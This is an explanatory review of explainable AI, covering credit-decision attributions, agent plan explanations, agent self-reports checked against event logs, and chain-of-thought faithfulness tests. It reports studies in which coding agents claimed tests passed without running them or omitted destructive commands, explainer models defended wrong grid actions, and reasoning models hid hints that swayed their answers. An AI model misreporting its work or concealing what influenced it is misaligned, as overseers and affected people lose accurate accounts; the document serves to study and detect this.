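In the worst case, the shares are no better than a coin toss for judging whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a reader who uses the shares to make this judgment. They add the reader's chance of being right for the hardest model in which risk rises to the chance for the hardest model in which it falls, and prove that the total cannot exceed 1. A coin toss also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

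For example, suppose a model uses only income and predicts a 42% risk for an applicant who earns €2,000, while the comparison group's average is 30%. Completeness fixes income's share at the difference, 12 percentage points. The share would be the same whether an extra €100 raised her risk or lowered it, because it also depends on the model's predictions for people whose incomes are far from hers. The model's designer could produce any share by changing only those predictions, without changing the predictions at or near her income.

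This result does not apply to linear models such as the scorecard, because a reader who knows the comparison group's average can work out each weight from its share. But the problem also arises outside contrived cases. For one family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the share gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the shares showed which way a feature should change. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

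### Replies and repairs

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model again with changed inputs. Testing a single change is easy, but a broad search takes more runs. They calculate that testing whether a model responds to small changes in ten features could take about 20,000 runs, assuming a known limit on how fast its output changes. That is practical for most credit models, but the number of runs grows very quickly as features are added.

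Another approach is to attribute a prediction to correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, attribution to individual features can fail even for very simple functions, while attribution to groups can succeed. A lender could report "income and existing debts" as one reason, which would be less precise but less arbitrary than reporting each separately.

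*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the models' complexity. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some model behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. By this test, SHAP is uninformative for a decision tree of unlimited depth, but becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree's depth is limited. Making a model additive isn't enough, because the curve for each feature could still jump up and down without limit. Collecting more explanations doesn't help either, as long as their number is finite.

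The result for counterfactuals affects what the applicant can conclude from one. If the lender says only that payments of €540 would have led to approval, she cannot conclude that €530 would too, since a complex model could refuse her again. If the lender can guarantee that this is the smallest change of any kind that would have led to approval, she learns that every smaller change would have failed. Most search programs cannot guarantee this. A lender can also design its model so that lower payments never increase the risk, and tell her so. Any payment below €540 would then be enough, provided that nothing else changed.

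Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that passes their test may still give the reader very little information. All these fixes also assume that the company is honest. A company that wants to hide its real reasons can produce post-hoc explanations that look innocent.

### Match the reasons to the reader

The best method depends on what the reader wants to do.

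| Reader | Question | Suitable reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What can I correct or change? | The data used, and several counterfactuals that the lender has checked by running the model |
| Loan officer | Has the score missed something important? | Shares with a named comparison group, and the original documents |
| Developer | Is the model using something it shouldn't? | Several attribution methods, followed by direct tests of anything suspicious |
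| Regulator | Does the model treat groups differently? | Results for many people, and access to run the model |

Attribution is safest with developers, who can investigate any share that surprises them. Regulators also need large-scale statistics, which Wachter and colleagues point out are better at revealing systematic bias than individual explanations of either kind. For applicants and loan officers, the explanation that is easiest to read isn't necessarily the best. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a loan study in which people found counterfactuals harder to understand but made more accurate decisions with them.

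The applicant's letter can combine both kinds of reason:

> We estimated a 42% risk that you would not repay the loan, and we refuse applications at 30% or more. The main reasons your risk was higher than our average applicant's were your two missed payments, your ten months in your job, and your debt payments of €750 a month on an income of €2,000. If you missed only one payment, we will approve the loan once you send us proof. We would also have approved it if your debt payments had been €540 or less and nothing else had changed.

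Everything in this letter follows from the scorecard and the stated comparison. With a black-box model, the main reasons listed would also depend on the lender's choice of attribution method.

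## Explain what an agent plans and what it did

A refusal letter explains one prediction, but each of an agent's choices also depends on its earlier choices and on what it expects to happen next. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes but brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. A feature attribution that named the distance to the other vehicle would leave out the alternatives, such as slowing down gently, and the expected result of each. Montese's fuller answer is that the car had two goals, changing lanes and staying safe, and prioritized safety when the other vehicle appeared.

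### What an explainable agent has to store

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) uses the term explainable agency for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. An agent with this ability could answer the supervisor's questions in Sado and colleagues' example of the robot back from exploring. It should also be able to say what it expected from each alternative, give as much detail as the listener wants, and explain itself in terms of goals, beliefs and activities familiar to people.

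An agent can explain its plans and actions only if it stores its options, expectations and reasons while it works. A delivery robot that saves only its final route cannot report later that it rejected a shorter one because of a locked door. It could still produce a likely-sounding reason, but Langley (2019) argues in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* that a plausible story made up afterwards should not count as an explanation. On this view, agents should make their decisions transparently from the start, which rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets and would exclude most agents in use today.

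### "Why this and not that?"

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive, meaning that people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. Most often, in 75 questions, they asked why the plan included a particular action at all.

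To answer such a question, their software turns the user's alternative into an extra rule, makes a new plan that obeys it and shows the two plans side by side. In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to store two pallets. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, although Jerry will not bring the pallet until near the end. The user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom prepares the shelf at minute 17 and gets in Jerry's way, and the work finishes 7.5 minutes later than before. Tom also doesn't use the time freed by preparing the shelf later for anything useful, so the early start makes sense.

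The comparison shows what the alternative would lead to, not how the planning software arrived at its first plan. It can also show that the user's alternative is better. Krarup and colleagues found that, on harder problems, adding a rule often led the software to a better plan than its original one, even though a program had generated the questions. For 86 of 840 such questions, the software found no plan in the time allowed, which does not show that those alternatives are impossible.

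### Correct the listener's picture of the task

A good plan can look wrong to someone who is mistaken about the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. To move a block, Fetch plans to pick it up, tuck in its arm, drive and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that Fetch may topple over sees tucking in the arm as a wasted step.

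Model reconciliation looks for the smallest set of corrections to the listener's picture after which the plan is the best one available. If M is the corrected picture, π is the robot's plan and C is the cost of a plan, the corrections must achieve

C(π, M) = min over all plans π′ of C(π′, M).

For the Fetch robot, one correction is enough: it can move only with its arm tucked in. The explanation can omit that the robot must also lower its body and that tucking in the arm does this.

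Such a short explanation can fail when the listener learns more. If she later learns that the body must be lowered, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can undermine.

Both kinds assume that the robot knows what the listener believes, but in practice it would have to guess. Several explanations may also be equally short, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users do not find them equally valuable.

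### Split the reward into reasons

Many agents have no written plan to compare or correct. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score that its designers define. It then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects from taking action a in situation s. That single number combines all the reasons for and against the action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, separate them by learning one value for each type of reward c, so that

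Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medicine and can take either a crowded corridor or a longer, empty one. The numbers below are invented.

| Type of reward | Empty corridor | Crowded corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | −2 | −12 | +10 |
| Not disturbing people | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Arriving on time | 14 | 19 | −5 |
| Saving battery | −6 | −3 | −3 |
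| Total | 5 | 0 | +5 |

The robot takes the empty corridor because that route has the higher total. Its disadvantages add up to 8, but its lower risk of collisions alone is worth 10. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, together with the main disadvantages it has to overcome. Here, the explanation would be that the robot took the longer route because avoiding collisions matters more than arriving sooner.

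This explanation uses the same numbers as the decision, so it is faithful if each number describes what the agent will do. An older training method gets these numbers wrong because it learns each value as if the other rewards didn't exist. In a simple grid game, an agent trained this way stopped next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its values included future rewards from collecting some gold and then the treasure, but the combined values never led it to collect either. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that another method learns the correct values, at least for problems small enough to store a separate value for every situation and action.

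The numbers can also surprise an agent's developers. In a spacecraft-landing game, the researchers found that the penalty for crashing hardly affected the agent's decisions, even close to the ground. The agent responded almost entirely to small extra rewards the game's designers had added to speed up learning, such as those for moving slowly and being near the landing pad.

A total does not show when each part of it will occur. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that predicts the outcome at each future step, for the chosen action and for its alternatives. For the hospital robot, this might show that nearly all the risk in the crowded corridor comes in the first few metres.

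### Reasons that only sound right

Another approach is to train a second model to write the reasons. For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) asked 60 people to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river, and to explain each move aloud. They used more than 2,000 of these explanations to train a neural network to turn a game position and a move into a sentence. For a move to the right, it wrote, "I had cars to the left and in front of me".

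In a later study, 128 people rated such sentences well above explanations picked at random from the players' own, but below the best human ones. A further study with 65 people compared a version of the network that used only the area around the frog with one that used the whole board. Forty-eight participants said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 said the other version did.

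These results are about plausibility, because the moves that people judged came from human players and there was no agent whose reasons the sentences could have matched. The researchers had found that an agent needs only a small area of the board to play well, but the whole-board version could also mention things outside that area. Ehsan and colleagues say that their rationales need not reveal how an agent decides. They value them because they are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand, and suggest adding more technical explanations where necessary. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) points out that the Frogger study mainly measured whether people felt they understood, not whether they did anything better.

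### Three records of the same work

Language models can write rationales like these without special training. Montese asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that contain such models. Whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation is a separate problem, but people can check what it writes about its actions, because an agent built on a language model usually leaves three records:

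- The stated plan is what the agent writes that it will do.
- The event log is a list of the agent's actions, made by the surrounding software and not by the agent.
- The self-report is the agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these records in a public collection of 5,851 sessions where developers used coding agents on their own projects. The logs contained 355,942 tool calls (actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command). About 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

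The researchers measured how much each report left out with the formula

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions).

Suppose an agent takes 59 actions and then reports that it fixed a bug, updated a settings file, added a test and found that all tests pass. The first three claims each match an edit in the log, but the fourth has no matching action because the agent never ran the tests. Omission, the share of actions missing from the report, is then 1 − 3/59, or 94.9%.

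The example is typical, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Across the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, the average report left out 90.6% of the agent's actions. This share was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that omits most actions is not much of a warning sign.

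The researchers also had a language model read 5,289 reports and list the types of action each implied, such as reading, editing or running a command. They compared each list with the log using an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when actions are missing or extra. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The test ignored the order of the actions and which files they affected, so a reader who needs those details would recover less.

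Both measures penalise any short report. The study matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims about 59 actions can't bring omission below 93%, even if all four are true. A true statement that the agent renamed something in 20 files would count as covering only one edit. A list of four correct actions out of 59 gets an F1 score of only 0.13. These figures show how little of the work a report describes, but not whether the description is true.

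### The check that failed

The study could not determine how many claims were true. Simple rules matched a claim to the log if the claim named a file or command that appeared there. A language model judged about half of all claims, which was most of those the rules did not match. To test the model, the researchers took 99 claims it had judged and, without seeing its verdicts, decided whether the log supported each one.

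| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model agreed with the human judgment on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. Most of the errors favoured the agent, as the model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%. The model classed 35% of claims in the whole study as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report this figure but draw no conclusions from it, and they think the true share is higher.

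The failure matters much less for omission. With four claims and 59 actions, omission must be between 93% and 100% whatever the model decides.

Some of the claims the human coder rejected were about important steps. One report stated that all tests passed, but the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another stated that the agent had created a new pull request, a proposal to add code to a project, but the log contained no command to create one.

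### Reports that drift back to the plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and a log, they did not carry out about 28% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had departed from its plan, so these departures were not a sign of bad work.

The researchers then asked whether reports follow the plan or the log when the two differ. Their score is the share of a report's steps that appear in the plan in the same order, minus the share that appear in the log in the same order. For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

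The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as execution departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports were typically closer to the plan.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carries out the whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log and a report cannot fit the plan better than the log. The correlation therefore probably overstates the drift, although large departures do not by definition make the score positive. The study does not show why the drift happens, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not treat it as evidence of intent to mislead. Someone reading a report should check the log when the agent has changed course.

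### Which omissions matter

A summary is meant to leave things out. A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and few developers need to know about every file the agent opened. The researchers accept this, so a low omission score is not a sensible target.

An omission matters if the missing fact would change what the reader does next. Such facts include actions that can't be undone, tests that failed or never ran, planned steps that the agent skipped, and changes that nobody asked for. Reporting these need not take much space. In the 5,851 sessions, only 1,148 actions (0.3%) looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. An agent could mention every one, since there was only about one for every five sessions.

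Serious omissions seem uncommon in some products but more common in others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, never mentioned a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 configurations never did. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps examined. However, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers complained about, even as problems became rarer overall.

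Claims of success need the most checking. *AgentSWE* (2026) found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

Even a real test run may not prove that the work is done. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to programs in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed a hidden set of tests. *GameSWE* (2026) had agents change video games that they could not run. In 70% of the 617 failed attempts, the agent submitted the work as complete, and in at least 31% it wrote that its checks had passed or that it had verified the work. Many of these agents had probably run the checks they mentioned, but the checks relied on the agents' own assumptions about the game.

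### Link each claim to the log

The operator should keep an event log that the agent can't edit, and link each claim in the agent's report to the log entry that supports it. The log should record each action with its time, target and result. A claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", should link to the check that established it. If there is no such check, the agent should say so in the report.

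*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between an action the agent really took and the broader result its report claims for that action. It recommends that reports state what the actions establish.

| The agent's report | The log | A report the log supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed the date bug." | Entry 31: edited the date code. Entry 44: 12 date tests passed. | "Changed the date code. 12 date tests pass." |
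| "All tests pass." | No run of the full test suite. | "I did not run the other tests." |
| Nothing | Entry 38: deleted the backup folder. | "Deleted the backup folder. This cannot be undone." |

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that creates such links. It runs alongside a coding agent, copies the session's records and draws a map from each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. In one trial, an agent added a function to a software library and the tests passed. The agent then noticed that the function might handle missing data wrongly, fixed it and tested again. The final report mentioned a single successful test run, while the map showed which run had covered which behaviour.

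LEDGER copies the records mechanically, but a language model decides which of them support a claim. The model in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study failed at a similar task, so LEDGER's model may accept records that don't adequately support the agent's claims. Kim, Miao and Liu treat the map as an aid and let the reader open the original entries. They demonstrated it on two sessions but did not test whether it helps people find errors, which are hard to spot in long logs.

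Ordinary software can make some links without a model. It can check whether a test command ran and succeeded, or find every deletion and add it to the report. An operator can start with these, since they cover several of the most important omissions.

Linked logs are useful outside programming too. Suppose the lender's credit agent closes an application and reports that the applicant never sent her payslips. If the log shows that she uploaded them twice and the agent asked for them a third time, a loan officer can see the mistake at once. The applicant can see it only if the lender sends her those entries with the decision.

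## Check that the stated reasons are the real ones

An event log can show that the credit agent asked for the same payslips three times, but not why. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer or act. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's real reasons, so researchers change something in the input or the reasoning and see what else changes.

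### Change one factor and look for it in the reasons

The most common test, often called a hint test, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a case and record its answer.
2. Run it again with one added factor that points to a different answer, such as an expert's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to that answer.
4. Count how many of the explanations in these cases give the factor as a reason.

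Suppose the lender drops its scorecard and lets a language model approve or refuse loans. The lender takes 1,000 applications that the model approved and reruns each with a line added to the file: "A colleague thinks we should refuse this one." The model now refuses 120 of them. In 30 of the refusals, the reasons mention the colleague, and in the other 90, only things like debts and missed payments. The acknowledgement rate is 30/120, or 25%.

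Some of those 120 refusals may have nothing to do with the colleague's comment, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The lender can check this by rerunning the 1,000 original files without the comment. If the model refuses 20 of them, the comment probably caused only about 100 of the 120 refusals. If all 30 mentions are among those 100, the mention rate is 30%.

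The lender should also look at the 880 applications that the model still approved.

| | Reasons mention the colleague | Reasons do not | Share that mention the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Decision stayed the same | 220 | 660 | 25% |

With these counts, the stated reasons mention the colleague just as often when the comment made no difference as when it did, so the reader can't tell from a mention whether the comment mattered. The correlation between influence and mention is zero. If the reasons mentioned the colleague in 90 of the 120 decisions that the comment changed and in only 88 of the other 880, the correlation would be about 0.55.

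A low acknowledgement rate is good evidence that reasons are missing, but a high rate is weaker evidence of honesty because it covers only the factor tested. A model's explanations might include the colleague's comment every time and always omit the applicant's postcode, even when the postcode affected the decision. The lender should therefore first test the factors it would least like to find influencing decisions, such as names and postcodes.

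### What hint tests have found

Hint tests of written reasoning go back to 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date, then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

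In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is not evidence that an explanation gives the real reasons.

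In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. The five kinds of hint that add text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference, and the kind of hint mattered more.

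| What the hint told the model | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models were least open about social pressure, which is the kind that a colleague's comment would exert.

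These results do not show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The judging method can change the scores considerably. Under a second method, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 98.9% instead of 68.3%.

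The results also depend on which text the tester reads. Reasoning models usually produce a long thinking text and then a shorter answer, which is the part users usually see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but an answer may also omit the hint simply because it is short. The search is also approximate, since it would count a sentence that mentions the professor's view only to dismiss it. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, so an operator should run the test on the text that people will receive.

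### Corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes

Another test is to delete or falsify a step in the stated reasoning. If the model still reaches the same answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, change one step in a model's written reasoning, delete everything after it and make the model continue from there. Suppose the lender's model writes that an applicant spends 37.5% of her income on debts, then refuses the loan. The tester changes the figure to 17.5% and reruns the model from that point. If it now approves the loan, the written figure affected the decision. If it writes a correction, the text still had some effect. If it refuses the loan again without mentioning the change, the written figure probably had no effect.

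For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the result depended on how hard the questions were.

| Questions | Correct answers without interference | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In school maths, the model ignored the planted error without mentioning it 94.5% of the time. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning mostly doesn't affect the answer on easy questions and affects it more on hard ones. However, they had altered numbers in the maths problems but statements in the others. When they altered statements in school maths, errors carried through in 6.5% of cases. In harder arithmetic, altered numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases, while altered statements led to wrong answers less than a quarter of the time. Difficulty therefore matters, but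 so does the kind of error.

A low figure in this test isn't always a bad sign. A model with special training in reasoning let fewer errors through, which may mean it was better at catching them. Operators also can't count on hard questions to make models write down their reasoning, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

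### Ask someone to predict the model's next decision

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in a similar case. To test this, the lender could show one group of loan officers several decisions with the model's reasons, and show another group the same decisions without the reasons. Both groups then predict the model's decisions on altered versions of the applications, for example with lower debts or a longer time in the job. The lender runs the model on these versions and counts the correct predictions. If the first group gets 70% right and the second 60%, the reasons added ten percentage points. The second group is necessary because people can guess, without seeing any reasons, that higher debts make a refusal more likely.

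An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation may let an observer reproduce the model's answer and still leave out a hint. For example, the loan officers would not discover the influence of a colleague's comment if none of the altered applications contained one.

Stated reasons also do little to help predict a decision if they stay the same when the decision changes. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models a false document and compared their reasoning under two prompts. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these cases had an average similarity of 0.784, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions.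 In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both times described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar. Under one prompt it then partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician, and under the other it rejected the claim.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. One prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, so the same facts could honestly lead to different answers. The similarity score also mostly reflects the topic, so two people who disagree about Seki could still score as similar because they would mention the same comet.

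An agent's report of its own state can also change when its situation has not. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave agents built on four leading models of 2025 an impossible task, in which a system rejected all the data they submitted. None of the 200 runs succeeded. With every action, the agents had to rate their strain from 1 to 7. One of their tools was described as resetting their "internal processing state" but had no effect on the task. After they used it, the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, and one agent's description of its state went from "stuck" to "ready to continue". A neutral tool had a smaller effect.

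Szeider acknowledges that the ratings might accurately reflect some internal state that the tool's wording can change. Even so, they are not a reliable measure of progress. An operator who wants an agent to stop and ask for help when it is stuck should count the failed attempts in the event log.

### A fluent explainer on a power grid

Some operators add a separate language model to explain what an agent is doing. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) audits this arrangement on data from the German power grid. The agent estimated demand every hour and adjusted generation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each wrote a one-sentence explanation of every action.

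For ten hours, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from this period mentioned a problem. When the reading was 52,780 megawatts and the true figure was 52,180, GPT-4o described the agent's response as a routine reaction to rising demand.

That explanation was faithful, because the agent had acted on the false reading. But a faithful explanation can still mislead an operator when the agent is mistaken about the world, so someone also has to check the data. The explainers had little chance of noticing the false reading, though, because they had no second source of readings, they had been told to avoid the maths, and the agent's estimates were normally off by about 400 megawatts anyway. The audit tested only one size of error and did not check whether a simple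 statistical alarm would have caught it.

The researchers also collected cases in which the agent changed generation in the wrong direction even though its own planning software rated an opposite action higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini in 19 of 20. The explanations gave the correct figures but presented the mistakes as caution or as a way to smooth demand.

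The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which assumes that there was a good reason, and Raval and colleagues did not test a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data. With 20 cases per model, the true rate for GPT-4o could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. All the cases came from about eight days of data, the researchers kept no clear record of how they selected them, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models or other settings. Still, operators can easily copy the test by giving the explainer actions they already know to be wrong and counting how many it defends.

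### The dispute over chain-of-thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They set four criteria, which are easiest to see in a refusal that cites two missed payments:

- **Causal relevance:** each step makes a difference. If "two missed payments" could become "none" without affecting the refusal, that step is irrelevant.
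- **Causal dependence:** the decision comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else, such as a colleague's comment.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every factor that was critical to the decision, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three criteria. If a model refuses a loan because of an arithmetic error, a faithful explanation has to include the error. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not strictly required, but later call all four criteria jointly necessary.

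They expect stated reasoning to fall short because a language model does many calculations in parallel but writes its explanation one step at a time. The explanation can even contradict the calculation. In one type of case, a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then a few lines later uses the correct length of 13 without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would reach a different answer than the model did.

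Many researchers rely on such reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35.

Zaman and Srivastava, replying to an earlier version of this argument, object that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short explanation leaves things out, so omitting the hint does not make the rest false. On three small models, hint tests classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced such explanations with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. The explanations had therefore affected those answers, even though they did not mention the hint.

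They also asked for many explanations of each answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model usually leaves the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its explanations would do about as well, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. Small models hardly ever mentioned less conspicuous hints, even after many attempts, but that does not rule out random mentions, since something very rare stays rare in 16 attempts. Whatever the reason for the omission, an applicant receives only one letter, which may leave the hint out.

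Their evidence from swapping the reasoning is stronger. Suppose the lender's model has a 10% chance of refusing an application. If the colleague's comment is in the file but the tester makes the model use its original reasoning, the chance rises to 25%. If the tester removes the comment but supplies the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence, which never mentions the colleague, the chance rises to 40%. Then

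direct effect of the comment = 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points

indirect effect, through the reasoning = 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points.

Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect with the professor's hint for all three small models on every set of questions. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and was not just an explanation added afterwards.

This answers the charge that the reasoning has no effect, but it does not help the applicant much. Her letter cites missed payments, which did contribute to the refusal. But she would probably have got the loan if a colleague had not commented on her file, and she cannot challenge a comment she has never heard of. For her, an omission matters if it hides something she could have contested. Barez and colleagues reply to Zaman and Srivastava in a single sentence that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous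 risk. The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since neither believes that all stated reasoning is faithful or that a hint test is enough on its own.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose a different use for stated reasons. They doubt that altering inputs can show what a language model relied on. A model may change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also give the same answer after someone removes all the relevant words, because it is drawing on what it learned in training. Repeated runs and harmless edits can reveal the first problem but not the second.

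One suggestion is to treat the model's reasons as arguments for a person to check. A medical system, for example, could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. The reasons then serve to justify the output rather than to explain what caused it. If a model recommends refusing a loan because of two missed payments, a loan officer can confirm them in the bank statements and decide whether they warrant a refusal, without knowing what influenced the model.

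This works only if the officer really makes the decision. If the model has already refused the loan, the applicant needs to know what the model relied on. The Court of Justice's ruling on CK's phone contract entitles her to be told the principles "actually applied". Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Train models to disclose what influenced them

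Cheah, Siegel and colleagues turned the hint test into a training method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They added either a random word or a biased opinion to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The model earned a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an addition that changed the answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

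This reward is easy to exploit if most additions make no difference. In the lender's test, a model that never mentioned the colleague would earn it in 880 of 1,000 cases. The researchers therefore used equal numbers of additions that had changed the answer and additions that had not.

The two trained models were small by current standards, with about 8 billion adjustable settings each. Training raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and the kind of addition. If a model makes both kinds of error equally often, a correlation of 0.66 means it is right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

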